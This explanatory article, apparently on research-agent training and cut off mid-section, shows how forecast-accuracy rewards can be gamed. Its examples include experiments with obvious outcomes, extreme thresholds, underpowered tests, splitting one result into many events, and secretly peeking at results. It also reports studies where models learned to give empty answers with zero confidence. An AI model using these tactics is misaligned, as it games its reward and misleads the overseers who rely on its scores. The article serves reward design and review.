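# Gaming forecast-accuracy rewards by choosing experiments with obvious outcomes

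## How a research agent is scored on predictions of its own experiments

A research agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with access to software tools, that reads papers, proposes experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results with little supervision. One way to train or test such an agent is to ask it, before an experiment runs, how likely a particular result is, and then reward it according to how close its stated probability was to the actual outcome. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces these scoring methods to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted to encourage honest forecasts and compare forecasters. Unlike a weather forecaster, a research agent may be able to choose the events it predicts, and it can then earn a nearly perfect score by proposing experiments whose results nobody doubts.

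### From proposal to reward

The agent first writes a proposal stating a question, a method, the data or models it needs and a way of measuring the result. It then commits to a *registered event*, a precisely stated result that will either occur or not. An example is "The new method's error on the test set is at least one percentage point below the baseline's", provided the proposal also specifies the test set, the baseline and the number of repetitions. "The new method works better" is too vague, because two readers could disagree about whether it came true. The agent assigns a probability to the event, and after that it may not change either one.

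Research agents may not record a forecast before an experiment unless they are required to. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an agent that searched for an algorithm to find recurring patterns in DNA. When the prompt only told it to follow the scientific method, the agent tended to skip the prediction or write its hypothesis after the fact. Smith therefore made it save a numerical range for the expected score to a file before it wrote any code. The robot-navigation system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* keeps each prediction and its outcome together on an unchangeable experiment card, so no one can rewrite a failed hypothesis. The instructions in *SciGame* (2026), a set of scientific discovery games for agents, go further by requiring a numerical forecast of every requested measurement under every hypothesis still under consideration.

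Either the agent or a separate system then runs the experiment. The evaluation in Kanke's *rTaste* (2026) uses a separate system, and its agents propose and forecast experiments but are not trained on the results. The experiment produces a number that determines whether the event occurred, and a scoring formula compares that outcome with the agent's predicted probability.

The last step is to use the score as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more frequent. A survey by Xu et al. (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, covers several systems that use forecast scores this way. In *FutureWorld* (2026), for example, an agent searches for evidence on an unresolved real-world question and states a probability. Once the answer is known, the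 agent's reward is the negative squared error of its forecast. If it fails to state a valid probability, it receives −1, the lowest possible reward.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) rewards the model only for the score of its forecasts, with no separate reward for the reasoning behind them. The model forecasts each question several times, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, so a forecast gains only by scoring above that average. Training also omits the common penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, because that penalty would make the model trade off forecast quality against similarity to that version.

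Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied this kind of training to experimental results in biology. Their model reads a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells, along with the results of related experiments. It then states the probability that the hypothesis is true, and its answer is checked against a real experiment it has not seen. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, whereas Kanke's agents devised their own experiments but did not learn from their scores. Combining the two designs would give the full loop, in which an agent proposes an experiment, registers a prediction, runs the experiment, receives a score and changes in response.

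### Why developers want such a reward

Reinforcement learning needs many rewards, and most judgments about research are slow and expensive to obtain. Forecasts of experiments are an exception because they can be checked against the results, without an expert or a second model assessing the proposal. According to *my research process understanding and cultivating research*, a forum post on research skills, an experiment can produce a result within hours or days, while feedback on whether the underlying idea was good can take months.

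Forecasts are also useful in their own right, since expectations about results help decide what to run. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes the cost that makes this attractive. Testing a single proposal for improving a language model means training that model, so the system in that work asks another language model to predict the gain and rewards the proposer on the prediction. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the ideal choice of the next experiment takes the form of a recurrence:

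V(H) = min over e of [ c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) · V(H after o) ]

H is the current set of hypotheses, e is a possible experiment, c(e) is its cost, and o is one of its possible outcomes. The sum runs over all these outcomes. V(H) is the expected cost of continuing until there is no more need to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. P(o | e, H) is a forecast of the experiment's result. An agent that gets this forecast wrong will misjudge which experiment is worth its cost, even if the rest of the calculation is right.

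Choosing experiments better could save a lot of computing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures skill in designing experiments by the computation it saves, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the expert's experimental computing has twice the skill. By this measure, doubling a laboratory's skill is equivalent to doubling its computing budget for experiments.

Igoe and colleagues tested whether better forecasts lead to better choices of experiment. They gave their system a hypothesis and sixteen candidate experiments with hidden results, and let it reveal one result at a time. For each candidate, the system used probabilities from a forecast-trained model to calculate the expected information gain, which is how much seeing the result would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. Its first choice reduced that uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average. The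 best of the models that picked an experiment directly, without this calculation, achieved 0.062 bits, and random choice achieved 0.023. The benefit depended on the calculation, because the forecast-trained model did no better than models without that training when asked to pick an experiment directly.

Models without such training have much room to improve. Igoe and colleagues tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that neither forecast significantly better than a rule that answers 50% every time. In Smith's runs, the actual score fell inside the agent's predicted range 32 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the configuration. Most misses were on the low side, and the predictions did not improve during a run, although the agent could read its earlier predictions and their results.

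Smith nevertheless doubts that scoring the predictions would help, because it would give the agent a second target to optimize that is not guaranteed to track the quality of its work. This is an opinion that Smith did not test. Smith did find that agents that wrote no predictions did no worse than agents that followed the full procedure. That result bears on whether writing predictions down is useful, but it doesn't show what training on them would do, so the worry about a second target is harder to dismiss.

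### Scores, beliefs and base rates

Let p be the probability the agent actually assigns to the registered event, and let q be the probability it reports, which may differ from p if misreporting improves its score. Let r be the probability an informed outsider would assign after reading the registration, without the agent's private information. The outcome y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

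The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between report and outcome, (q − y)². It runs from 0 for a confident forecast that came true to 1 for a confident forecast that failed, so lower is better. A reward should rise with quality, and the *accuracy reward* therefore turns the scale round:

accuracy reward = 1 − (q − y)²

Igoe and colleagues used this formula to train two versions of their model. If an agent reports q = 0.7 and the event occurs, the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 and the reward is 0.91. If the event does not occur, the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49 and the reward is 0.51.

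The formula owes its popularity to a property called properness. A *proper scoring rule* is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief about a given event, and the rule is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. Write S(q, y) for the reward. Strict properness then means that, for every belief p and every report q different from p,

p · S(p, 1) + (1 − p) · S(p, 0) > p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

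Witkowski and colleagues credit Brier's 1950 paper with the result that 1 − (q − y)² meets this condition. For example, an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 on average if it reports 0.7. Reporting 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 on average, and reporting 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever the outcome. A rule that only rewarded the agent for being on the right side of 50% would not meet the condition, because a report of 0.51 would score the same as a report of 0.99.

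A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, and it doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who always reports the *base rate*, the frequency with which events of a given kind occur, is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

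Such a forecaster can also have a low Brier score. If events occur with frequency b and every forecast equals b, the average Brier score is b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the events occur and approaches zero as they become very rare or very common. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used Brier-type rewards to train an agent to predict, at each step of a task, whether it would succeed. The agent's Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, depending on the exact reward. But success followed only 5.7% of the steps, so a constant forecast of 5.7% would have scored 0.054. The agent became somewhat better at telling coming successes from failures, but much of the improvement in its score came from learning that it usually failed.

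### Four example experiments

Four machine-learning experiments cover the cases that matter. In each, the agent reports its belief honestly, so q = p.

| | Experiment and registered event | Agent's belief p | Outsider's probability r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious | A trained model beats an untrained one on the test set | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B, noise | One random seed beats another under the same training recipe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
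| C, informative | A new regularizer cuts test error by at least one percentage point | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D, peeked | An event that looks as open as C, but the agent has already run the experiment in private | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Experiment A is an example of an obvious experiment. Any informed observer could predict its outcome almost with certainty, and running it confirms what everybody already believed.

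Experiment B compares two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the model's starting values and the order of the data. Which run ends up ahead is close to a coin toss, so nobody can forecast it. Researchers also learn little from the result, because no hypothesis of interest depends on it.

Experiment C is the kind a research manager would hope for. It tests a regularizer, a change to training that discourages a model from memorizing its examples. Informed outsiders are evenly divided on whether it will bring a full point of improvement. The agent has investigated, perhaps by studying where the existing model fails, and has grounds for putting the chance at 80%. The result will settle an open question and test the agent's reasoning.

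An outsider who reads only the registration cannot tell D from C, but for D the agent's confidence comes from *peeking*, which means learning an experiment's result, through a private run or a leak, before registering the forecast. Its belief is 0.99 rather than 1 because a rerun might still come out differently.

### Control over both the forecast and the event

In Igoe and colleagues' training, the researchers controlled the questions. They excluded hypotheses whose answer was nearly always the same and balanced the rest so that half were true. In the full loop, the agent chooses both its report q and the event that determines y. A proper scoring rule gives an honest report the highest expected score on whatever event the agent has registered, but it does not constrain which event the agent registers. The agent can therefore raise its reward by learning to forecast better or by choosing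 events that are easier to forecast. The accuracy reward does not distinguish between these, and for an honest, well-informed agent it is highest on experiments with obvious outcomes.

Training can reinforce choosing experiments with obvious outcomes even if the agent isn't deliberately scheming. When every attempt in a group answers the same question, subtracting the group's average reward removes much of the effect of the question's difficulty, so the remaining differences mostly reflect the forecasts. But when each attempt proposes its own experiment, one attempt can beat the average just by choosing an outcome that is easier to predict, and training will make such choices more frequent.

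A similar problem arises in ordinary question answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. Rewarding only the accuracy of the stated confidence might have taught the models to give answers that were certain to be wrong and report no confidence in them. Damani and colleagues therefore added a point for each correct answer, and proved that the best strategy is then to give the answer most likely to be right and state an honest confidence in it. This solution doesn't work for experiments. Users of a question-answering system want correct answers, but a researcher has no general reason to want the registered event to occur, because refuting a hypothesis can be as informative as confirming it. A bonus for events that occur would also make experiment A even more attractive.

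## Why accuracy scores are highest on obvious experiments

An agent that reports its beliefs honestly can work out what an experiment is likely to earn before it registers anything, because the expected accuracy reward depends only on its belief p. If the event occurs, the Brier score is (1 − p)². If it does not, the Brier score is p². Weighting the two by the agent's own probabilities gives

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

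so the expected accuracy reward is

1 − p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1. The expected reward is therefore lowest, at 0.75, for a coin toss, and it climbs to 1 as the agent approaches certainty that the event will or won't happen. The expected reward is the same for an event with a 1% chance as for one with a 99% chance.

| Experiment | Belief p | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy reward |
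|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.990 |
| B, noise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C, informative | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| D, peeked | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.990 |

A and D tie for the highest reward, although nobody would learn anything from A and the agent already knows the result of D. Without investigating C, the agent would have given the same 50% forecast as the outsiders and expected a reward of 0.75, so the investigation added 0.09. Switching from C to A adds another 0.15 and requires no investigation. Even if more study raised the agent's confidence in C to 99%, the expected reward for C would only match that for A.

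Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, and can save the computing for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. The accuracy reward is therefore highest on the experiments that such a researcher would skip.

### Honest reports on badly chosen events

This is consistent with properness, which only means that the honest report has the best expected score on a given event. The honest reports, 0.99 for A and 0.5 for B, are the best ones for those events, but choosing between A and B means choosing p.

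In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that weather forecast scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A forecaster in a region with steady weather can outscore a better one in a region with changeable weather. Weather forecasters don't choose the events they predict, but a research agent can raise its score by proposing an experiment whose outcome is easier to predict.

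Question-answering models have a similar freedom, because they forecast whether their own answers are correct. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer accurately and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. It then gave empty or trivial answers with a stated confidence of zero. None of the answers were right, so its Brier score was a perfect 0.00. When the researchers applied the same reward only to the model's confidence and its analysis of that confidence, and not to its answers, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small model trained on a Brier reward solved 0.13% of the math test problems and had a Brier score of 0.0009. These results show that a model can make nearly perfect forecasts after it has stopped doing its task, but they can't show how strong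 the effect would be in a research agent, because these models controlled only their answers and not a research program.

### Why another proper score would not help

Let G(p) be the expected reward of an honest forecaster with belief p. For the accuracy reward, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is a shallow U with its lowest point at p = 1/2. Other proper scoring rules give curves with different depths or steepness, but none gives an upside-down U.

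To see why, suppose an agent reported 0.7 whatever it believed. Its expected reward would be 0.91p + 0.51(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. Every other report also gives a straight line. Because the reward is proper, the honest report has the highest line at each value of p, so G runs along the top of all the lines. The line for 0.7 touches G at p = 0.7, where both equal 0.79, and lies below it everywhere else. At p = 0.9, for example, the line is at 0.87 and G is at 0.91.

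A curve that runs along the top of a family of straight lines is *convex*, meaning that it can only bend upward. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, so between any two of its points it lies below the straight line joining them. No interior point can then be the highest, so the maximum must be at p = 0 or p = 1. An agent that is free to choose its events will do best at one of these extremes.

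Gneiting and Raftery proved, under mild technical conditions, that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if it derives from a strictly convex expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result back to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which covered events with a finite number of outcomes. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains how to recover the rule from the curve G. The tangent to G at the reported probability gives both rewards. Its height at p = 1 is the reward if the event occurs, and its height at p = 0 is the reward if it does not. For the accuracy reward, the tangent at 0.7 has a slope of 0.4 and reaches 0.91 at p = 1 and 0.51 at p = 0, the same two rewards as before.

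The curve doesn't have to be symmetric. Adding a bonus whenever the event occurs keeps the rule proper, because the agent's report doesn't affect the bonus. With a bonus of one point, the expected reward becomes 1 + p², which rises steadily from p = 0 to p = 1, so near-certain failures lose their appeal and near-certain successes become more attractive. A designer can choose which extreme earns the highest expected reward, but can't move the peak to the middle.

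Flattening the curve would not solve the problem either, because its bend rewards the agent for gaining knowledge. Before the agent investigates experiment C, its belief is 0.5 and its expected reward is 0.75. If the investigation is equally likely to move that belief to 0.8 or 0.2, the agent's expected reward afterward is 0.84 in both cases, a gain of 0.09. If G were a straight line, the investigation would add nothing to the expected reward. Neyman calls it intuitive that experts who are more certain expect higher scores, since better-informed experts ought to score better. This holds for a fixed event, where an honest forecaster needs information to become more certain. But an agent that picks the event can start out certain without having learned anything.

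The problem therefore affects every reward that makes honest reporting strictly best and depends only on the report and the outcome. A remedy must either make the reward depend on something else, such as how predictable the event looked to other people, or take the choice of event away from the agent.

### The logarithmic score

The best-known alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which gives a reward of ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The reward is zero for a fully confident forecast that comes true and negative otherwise. An honest forecaster expects

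p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This comes to −0.693 for B, −0.500 for C and −0.056 for A and D, so the order is the same as under the accuracy reward.

The expression is the negative of the *entropy* of the agent's belief, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy also limits information gain, because a yes-or-no result can't reduce uncertainty about any hypothesis by more than the entropy of the result itself. By the agent's own beliefs, the result of A can supply at most 0.08 bits, C at most 0.72 bits, and B at most 1 bit. The actual gain can be smaller, as with B, whose result bears on no hypothesis of interest. Still, an agent that maximizes its expected logarithmic score chooses the experiments with the lowest limit on what it could learn.

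The logarithmic score also gives the agent more reason to replace an almost certain event with an even more certain one. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the expected score by 6.9% of the gap between a coin toss and certainty, compared with 3.6% under the accuracy reward. A failed forecast of 99% scores −4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%. This should discourage overconfidence, but an agent can also avoid the penalty by choosing safer events.

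Damani and colleagues found that the steeper curve can lead a model to choose answers that are certain to be wrong. They gave a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw and state its confidence. The model could also give an invalid answer, which was always marked wrong. When trained with one point for a correct answer plus a Brier reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time. When the logarithmic score replaced the Brier reward, the model gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time and was never right. Under that reward, a certain failure earns 0, which is more than the expected reward of any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Models don't always learn to exploit this incentive, however. On a set of questions about factual passages, accuracy was 59.5% with the same logarithmic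 reward and 62.1% with the Brier reward.

### Rewarding calibration alone

If accuracy scores favor certainty, a developer might consider rewarding only calibration. The scorer would group events by the probability the agent gave them, then penalize the squared gap between each group's probability and how often its events occurred.

A hundred experiments like A, forecast at 99%, earn a perfect mark if 99 of the events occur, and so do a hundred like B, forecast at 50%, if 50 occur. Obvious experiments no longer earn a higher reward than noise, but informative experiments don't earn more than either, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the forecaster knows anything.

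Scoring forecasters on calibration can even penalize those who know more. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask of each whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win rather than 10%, and none of the others wins. The Brier score, for which lower is better, ranks the two correctly, at about 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the uninformed one.

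Calibration is also the easiest part of forecasting to fix afterwards. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that a statistical correction can, in principle, always make stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If events that an agent puts at 90% happen 70% of the time, anyone with its record can change those forecasts to 70%. But this correction can't separate more likely events from less likely ones if the agent gave them all the same probability.

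In practice, a calibration reward would still slightly favor obvious experiments. Observed frequencies vary by chance, so even a perfect forecaster has an expected squared gap of p(1 − p)/n over n independent events with probability p. With n = 100, this is 0.0025 for B and 0.0001 for A. C is at a further disadvantage because the agent must estimate its probability from incomplete evidence, whereas the odds of a coin toss are known in advance.

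### Mixing obvious successes with obvious failures

Murphy's decomposition, from *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), makes it possible to see where a good Brier score comes from. It splits the average score over a set of forecasts into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, group the forecasts by stated probability. Group k holds n_k of the N forecasts, all with the stated probability q_k, and its events occur with frequency f_k. The base rate over all N events is b. Then

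reliability = Σ (n_k / N)(q_k − f_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(f_k − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events. When someone else supplies the events, the forecaster can influence only reliability and resolution, but an agent that chooses its own events can also influence uncertainty. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the separation of reliability and resolution beyond the Brier score to proper scores in general.

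Suppose an agent runs 100 experiments like A and forecasts 99% each time. Its Brier score is an excellent 0.0099, but only because the uncertainty term in the decomposition is also 0.0099. Resolution is zero because the agent gave every experiment the same forecast. A developer might therefore decide to reward resolution.

The agent can get around this by rewording half of its events. For example, it can register "The untrained model beats the trained one" at 1% instead of "The trained model beats the untrained one" at 99%. It now has 50 events at 99% and 50 at 1%. If the frequencies match the forecasts, the base rate is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's frequency is 0.49 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.49² = 0.2401. Reliability is zero, and the Brier score is 0 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.0099, the same as before.

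| Set of 100 experiments | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, all at 99% | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Obvious, half at 99% and half at 1% | 0 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Noise, all at 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Informative, half at 80% and half at 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The mixed set of obvious experiments has more than two and a half times the resolution of the informative set. Resolution compares the agent with a forecaster who knows only the overall base rate and so answers 50% every time. That is a very weak baseline, since any informed person who read the registrations would match the agent on all 100 events. Requiring half of an agent's registered events to come true, as Igoe and colleagues did with the hypotheses they supplied, would therefore not be enough to prevent gaming if the agent wrote the events itself.

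### When a forecaster should skip a question

Human forecasters on public prediction platforms have faced a milder version of this choice for years, since they can usually decide which questions to answer. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but guesses at the coin tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves on the coin tosses, from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10. On a fixed set of questions, skill on the uncertain ones can therefore count for more. But a forecaster who may leave questions out can beat both with a score of 0.0475 by skipping every coin toss and answering 5% to the rest, which takes no knowledge beyond the base rate.

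Sempere and Lawsen (2021) showed in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* when a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip a question (Theorem 1). If the forecaster's current average is a(1 − a), with a no greater than 0.5, they should answer only questions whose probability is below a or above 1 − a. A question with probability p adds an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is higher (worse) than the current average whenever p lies between those limits. The forecaster should skip such a question even if they know its probability exactly.

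With an average Brier score of 0.09, which is 0.1 × 0.9, the forecaster should skip every experiment to which it assigns a probability between 10% and 90%, including B and C. The agent's well-founded 80% forecast on C will probably come true, but its expected Brier score is 0.16, which is worse than 0.09.

By Theorem 2, if the average Brier score is s², any forecast between s and 1 − s makes the average worse whatever happens. For an average of 0.09, s is 0.3, so the range runs from 30% to 70%. A forecast of 40%, for example, scores 0.16 if the event doesn't occur and 0.36 if it does, both worse than 0.09. A forecast of 80% is outside this range. It would score 0.04 if the event occurred, improving the average, and 0.64 if it didn't, making the average much worse.

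The better a forecaster's record, the more questions it should avoid. For a forecaster with an average score of 0.0475, Theorem 1 excludes every question with a probability between 5% and 95%. At an average of 0.0099, the excluded range widens to between 1% and 99%, so an agent that has built its record on experiments like A should refuse anything less obvious. Sempere and Lawsen object that platforms shouldn't reward skill at picking easier questions if they want better predictions about things people need to know. They also note that forecasters may treat a flawed score as feedback on their performance, so it can affect people who never set out to exploit it.

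### Average and total reward

Both theorems assume that the forecaster maximizes its average accuracy reward. If it maximizes the sum instead, it has no reason to skip a question, because each reward, 1 − (q − y)², is never negative. Even a coin toss forecast at 50% adds 0.75. With a limited budget, the forecaster should choose experiments by reward per unit of cost, and so run as many cheap ones as it can.

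For illustration, suppose the agent has 100 hours of computing. Experiment A takes one hour, B takes two and C takes twenty.

| Experiment | Number in 100 hours | Total accuracy reward | Total after subtracting 0.75 from each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, obvious | 100 | 99.0 | 24.0 |
| B, noise | 50 | 37.5 | 0 |
| C, informative | 5 | 4.2 | 0.45 |

Under the plain total, A earns more than twenty times as much as C, and even pure noise earns almost nine times as much as C. Subtracting 0.75 from each reward eliminates the reward for coin tosses, but A then earns more than fifty times as much as C. The gap widens because the subtraction removes about three-quarters of the reward for each obvious experiment and an even larger share of the reward for each informative one.

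Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which report is best or how experiments rank by average reward. But if rewards are summed, it affects how many experiments are worth running. If the reward is the negative Brier score, as in *FutureWorld*, every experiment with an uncertain outcome has a negative expected reward, so an agent that can stop at any time maximizes its expected total by running none.

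The points system on the prediction platform Metaculus rewarded forecasters for answering many questions. Sempere and Lawsen wrote in 2021 that it generally took points away only for forecasts that were both confident and wrong. One of them, then among the site's top 50 forecasters, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on many questions, without any thought.

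If a developer fixes the number of experiments the agent must run, the agent no longer has an incentive to run extra experiments that use few resources. Its total score is then its average score multiplied by that number, and it still gets the highest total by choosing only experiments with obvious outcomes.

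## How an agent learns to make outcomes predictable

An agent can look for experiments whose outcomes are obvious from the start, like experiment A. It can also design a test of an open question so that the outcome is almost certain. A reviewer who reads the registration and the logs can catch many of these designs, but each needs a different check.

### Six ways to make an outcome predictable

The simplest way to make an outcome predictable is to repeat a known result. For example, an agent might register a prediction that a language model with 7 billion parameters will outscore a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family on a standard test, when the developer has already published both scores. A reviewer can find such repeats by searching the literature. Kanke used two language models to do this, and they labeled each proposal as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it,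 or distinct. But a search finds only published results. Experiment A on a new dataset would pass as distinct, so a reviewer also needs a forecast from someone who has seen only the registration.

The agent can also choose a threshold that the result is sure to pass or sure to miss. Suppose that in experiment C the agent expects the regularizer to cut test error by 1.84 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The probability of a cut of at least t points is then

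p(t) = 1 − Φ(t − 1.84)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Registered event | Threshold t | Probability p | Expected accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rises by no more than 0.5 points | −0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Error falls by at least 1 point | 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Error falls by at least 1.84 points | 1.84 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Error falls by at least 4.2 points | 4.2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

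The training runs and measurements are the same in all four rows, so researchers could learn just as much from the data. But with an extreme threshold, the score no longer shows whether the agent understood the regularizer. A reviewer can compare the threshold with the gains from similar methods and with the variation between repeated runs. The choice of threshold mattered when four of Kanke's agents tested the same claim. The three that set it at 5 points passed and the one that set it at 8 missed, although the reviewers read all four results as support for the claim.

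A near-tautology is an event that the experiment's design makes true. For example, an agent saves ten versions of a model during training and picks the one with the highest validation accuracy. It then registers a prediction that this version will do at least as well on the validation set as the last one saved. The chosen version can't do worse, because the last version was one of the ten candidates. A reviewer can feed made-up results into the evaluation code and check whether any make the prediction false.

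Another way is to collect too little data to detect any effect and predict that none will appear. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, and the agent tests the old and new models on separate sets of 100 questions. It registers that the difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.055

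or 5.5 percentage points, which is much larger than the real gain of 2 points. The difference will be significant about 6.5% of the time, compared with 5% if the method did nothing. By forecasting 6%, the agent can expect a reward of about 0.94. But if a reader thought beforehand that the method had a 50% chance of producing this gain, a nonsignificant result should only lower that to 49.6%. An 80% chance of detecting the gain would require about 6,000 questions per model.

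A reviewer can ask what size of effect the experiment could reliably detect. Checking that the code ran as registered isn't enough, because a sound experiment can still fail to answer its question. Kanke's reviewers therefore also judged what the evidence showed about the hypothesis.

An agent that has one certain result can split it into many events. For example, it could register separately for each of 50 languages that a trained model beats an untrained one. This raises the total expected reward from 0.99 for a single event to 49.5, without any extra training runs. Splitting can also hide a poor score in an average. Registering nine such events alongside C raises the average expected reward from 0.84 to 0.975. A reviewer can look for events that depend on the same models and the same run, and count them as one experiment.

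The last way is peeking, as in experiment D. The agent might train the model in private and present the registered run as the first, or find the answer in a results file left in the code repository. The experiment may still be worth running, because outsiders don't know the outcome, but the agent's score doesn't reflect any forecasting skill. To look for peeking, a reviewer can compare the time of registration with logs of computing use and file access. Repeating the experiment won't expose it, because the result will usually be the same. High confidence doesn't prove it either, because the agent could have become confident through careful study. Small pilot runs are a normal part of research and are fine if the agent discloses them before registering its forecast, so that outsiders can take them into account.

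### Which of these require intent

Secretly running an experiment to learn the answer and splitting a result just to collect more rewards are both deliberate. The other four methods can result from ordinary mistakes and habits. An agent may repeat a known result because it missed a paper, set a low threshold out of caution, or write a tautology without noticing. It may use 100 test questions because its budget doesn't allow more. An agent can also see results early or split them without intending to game the reward. If it debugs its code on the full dataset, it may see the result before it registers a forecast, and a language model may have read the result during its original training. It may split a result because researchers often report results separately for each language or dataset.

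A reviewer usually can't tell from a registration whether the agent meant to exploit the score, but the effect on training is the same either way.

### How training selects for predictable outcomes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of its group. The difference is an estimate of the attempt's *advantage*.

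Suppose the prompt asks for an experiment and a forecast, and the agent chooses experiments A, B, C and D in four attempts. The mean expected reward across the attempts is 0.893.

| Attempt | Expected accuracy reward | Difference from the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| A, obvious | 0.990 | +0.098 |
| B, noise | 0.750 | −0.143 |
| C, informative | 0.840 | −0.053 |
| D, peeked | 0.990 | +0.098 |

Training therefore reinforces the obvious experiment and the peeking, and discourages the informative experiment. It also discourages noise, and a developer would want only this last effect.

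The pattern is harder to see in a single group. The events in A and D nearly always occur. When they do, C earns 0.96 if its own event also occurs, which is 0.033 above the group's average, and 0.36 if it doesn't, which is 0.417 below. C therefore gains a little in four groups out of five, but loses more in the fifth than it gains in the other four combined.

If all four attempts forecast the same experiment, its difficulty cancels out. For an event with probability p and a report q, the expected accuracy reward is

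1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) reflects how hard the event is to predict, and (q − p)² is the penalty for a wrong report. Suppose the four attempts all forecast C, whose true probability is 0.8, and report 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.99. Each expected reward contains the same p(1 − p), so subtracting the average removes it. The resulting differences are −0.056, +0.024, +0.034 and −0.002, with the correct report of 0.8 scoring highest. In the group with four different experiments, every report is honest, so (q − p)² is always zero and all the differences come from the choice of experiment. Training on that group therefore does nothing to improve the forecasts, which is one reason to have someone else assign the questions.

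Other common training methods would have the same problem. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares GRPO with two of them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) subtracts a reward predicted by a second model, and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. Both still push the model toward a higher expected reward, and A and D offer the highest.

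The agent may make this change in only some of its work. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that question-answering models can exploit a badly designed confidence reward on some questions but not others. A research agent might similarly keep proposing informative experiments where it is already confident but choose obvious ones elsewhere, so a reviewer who checked only a few proposals could miss the change.

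### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec found that this makes forecasts overconfident even when the reward is a proper score.

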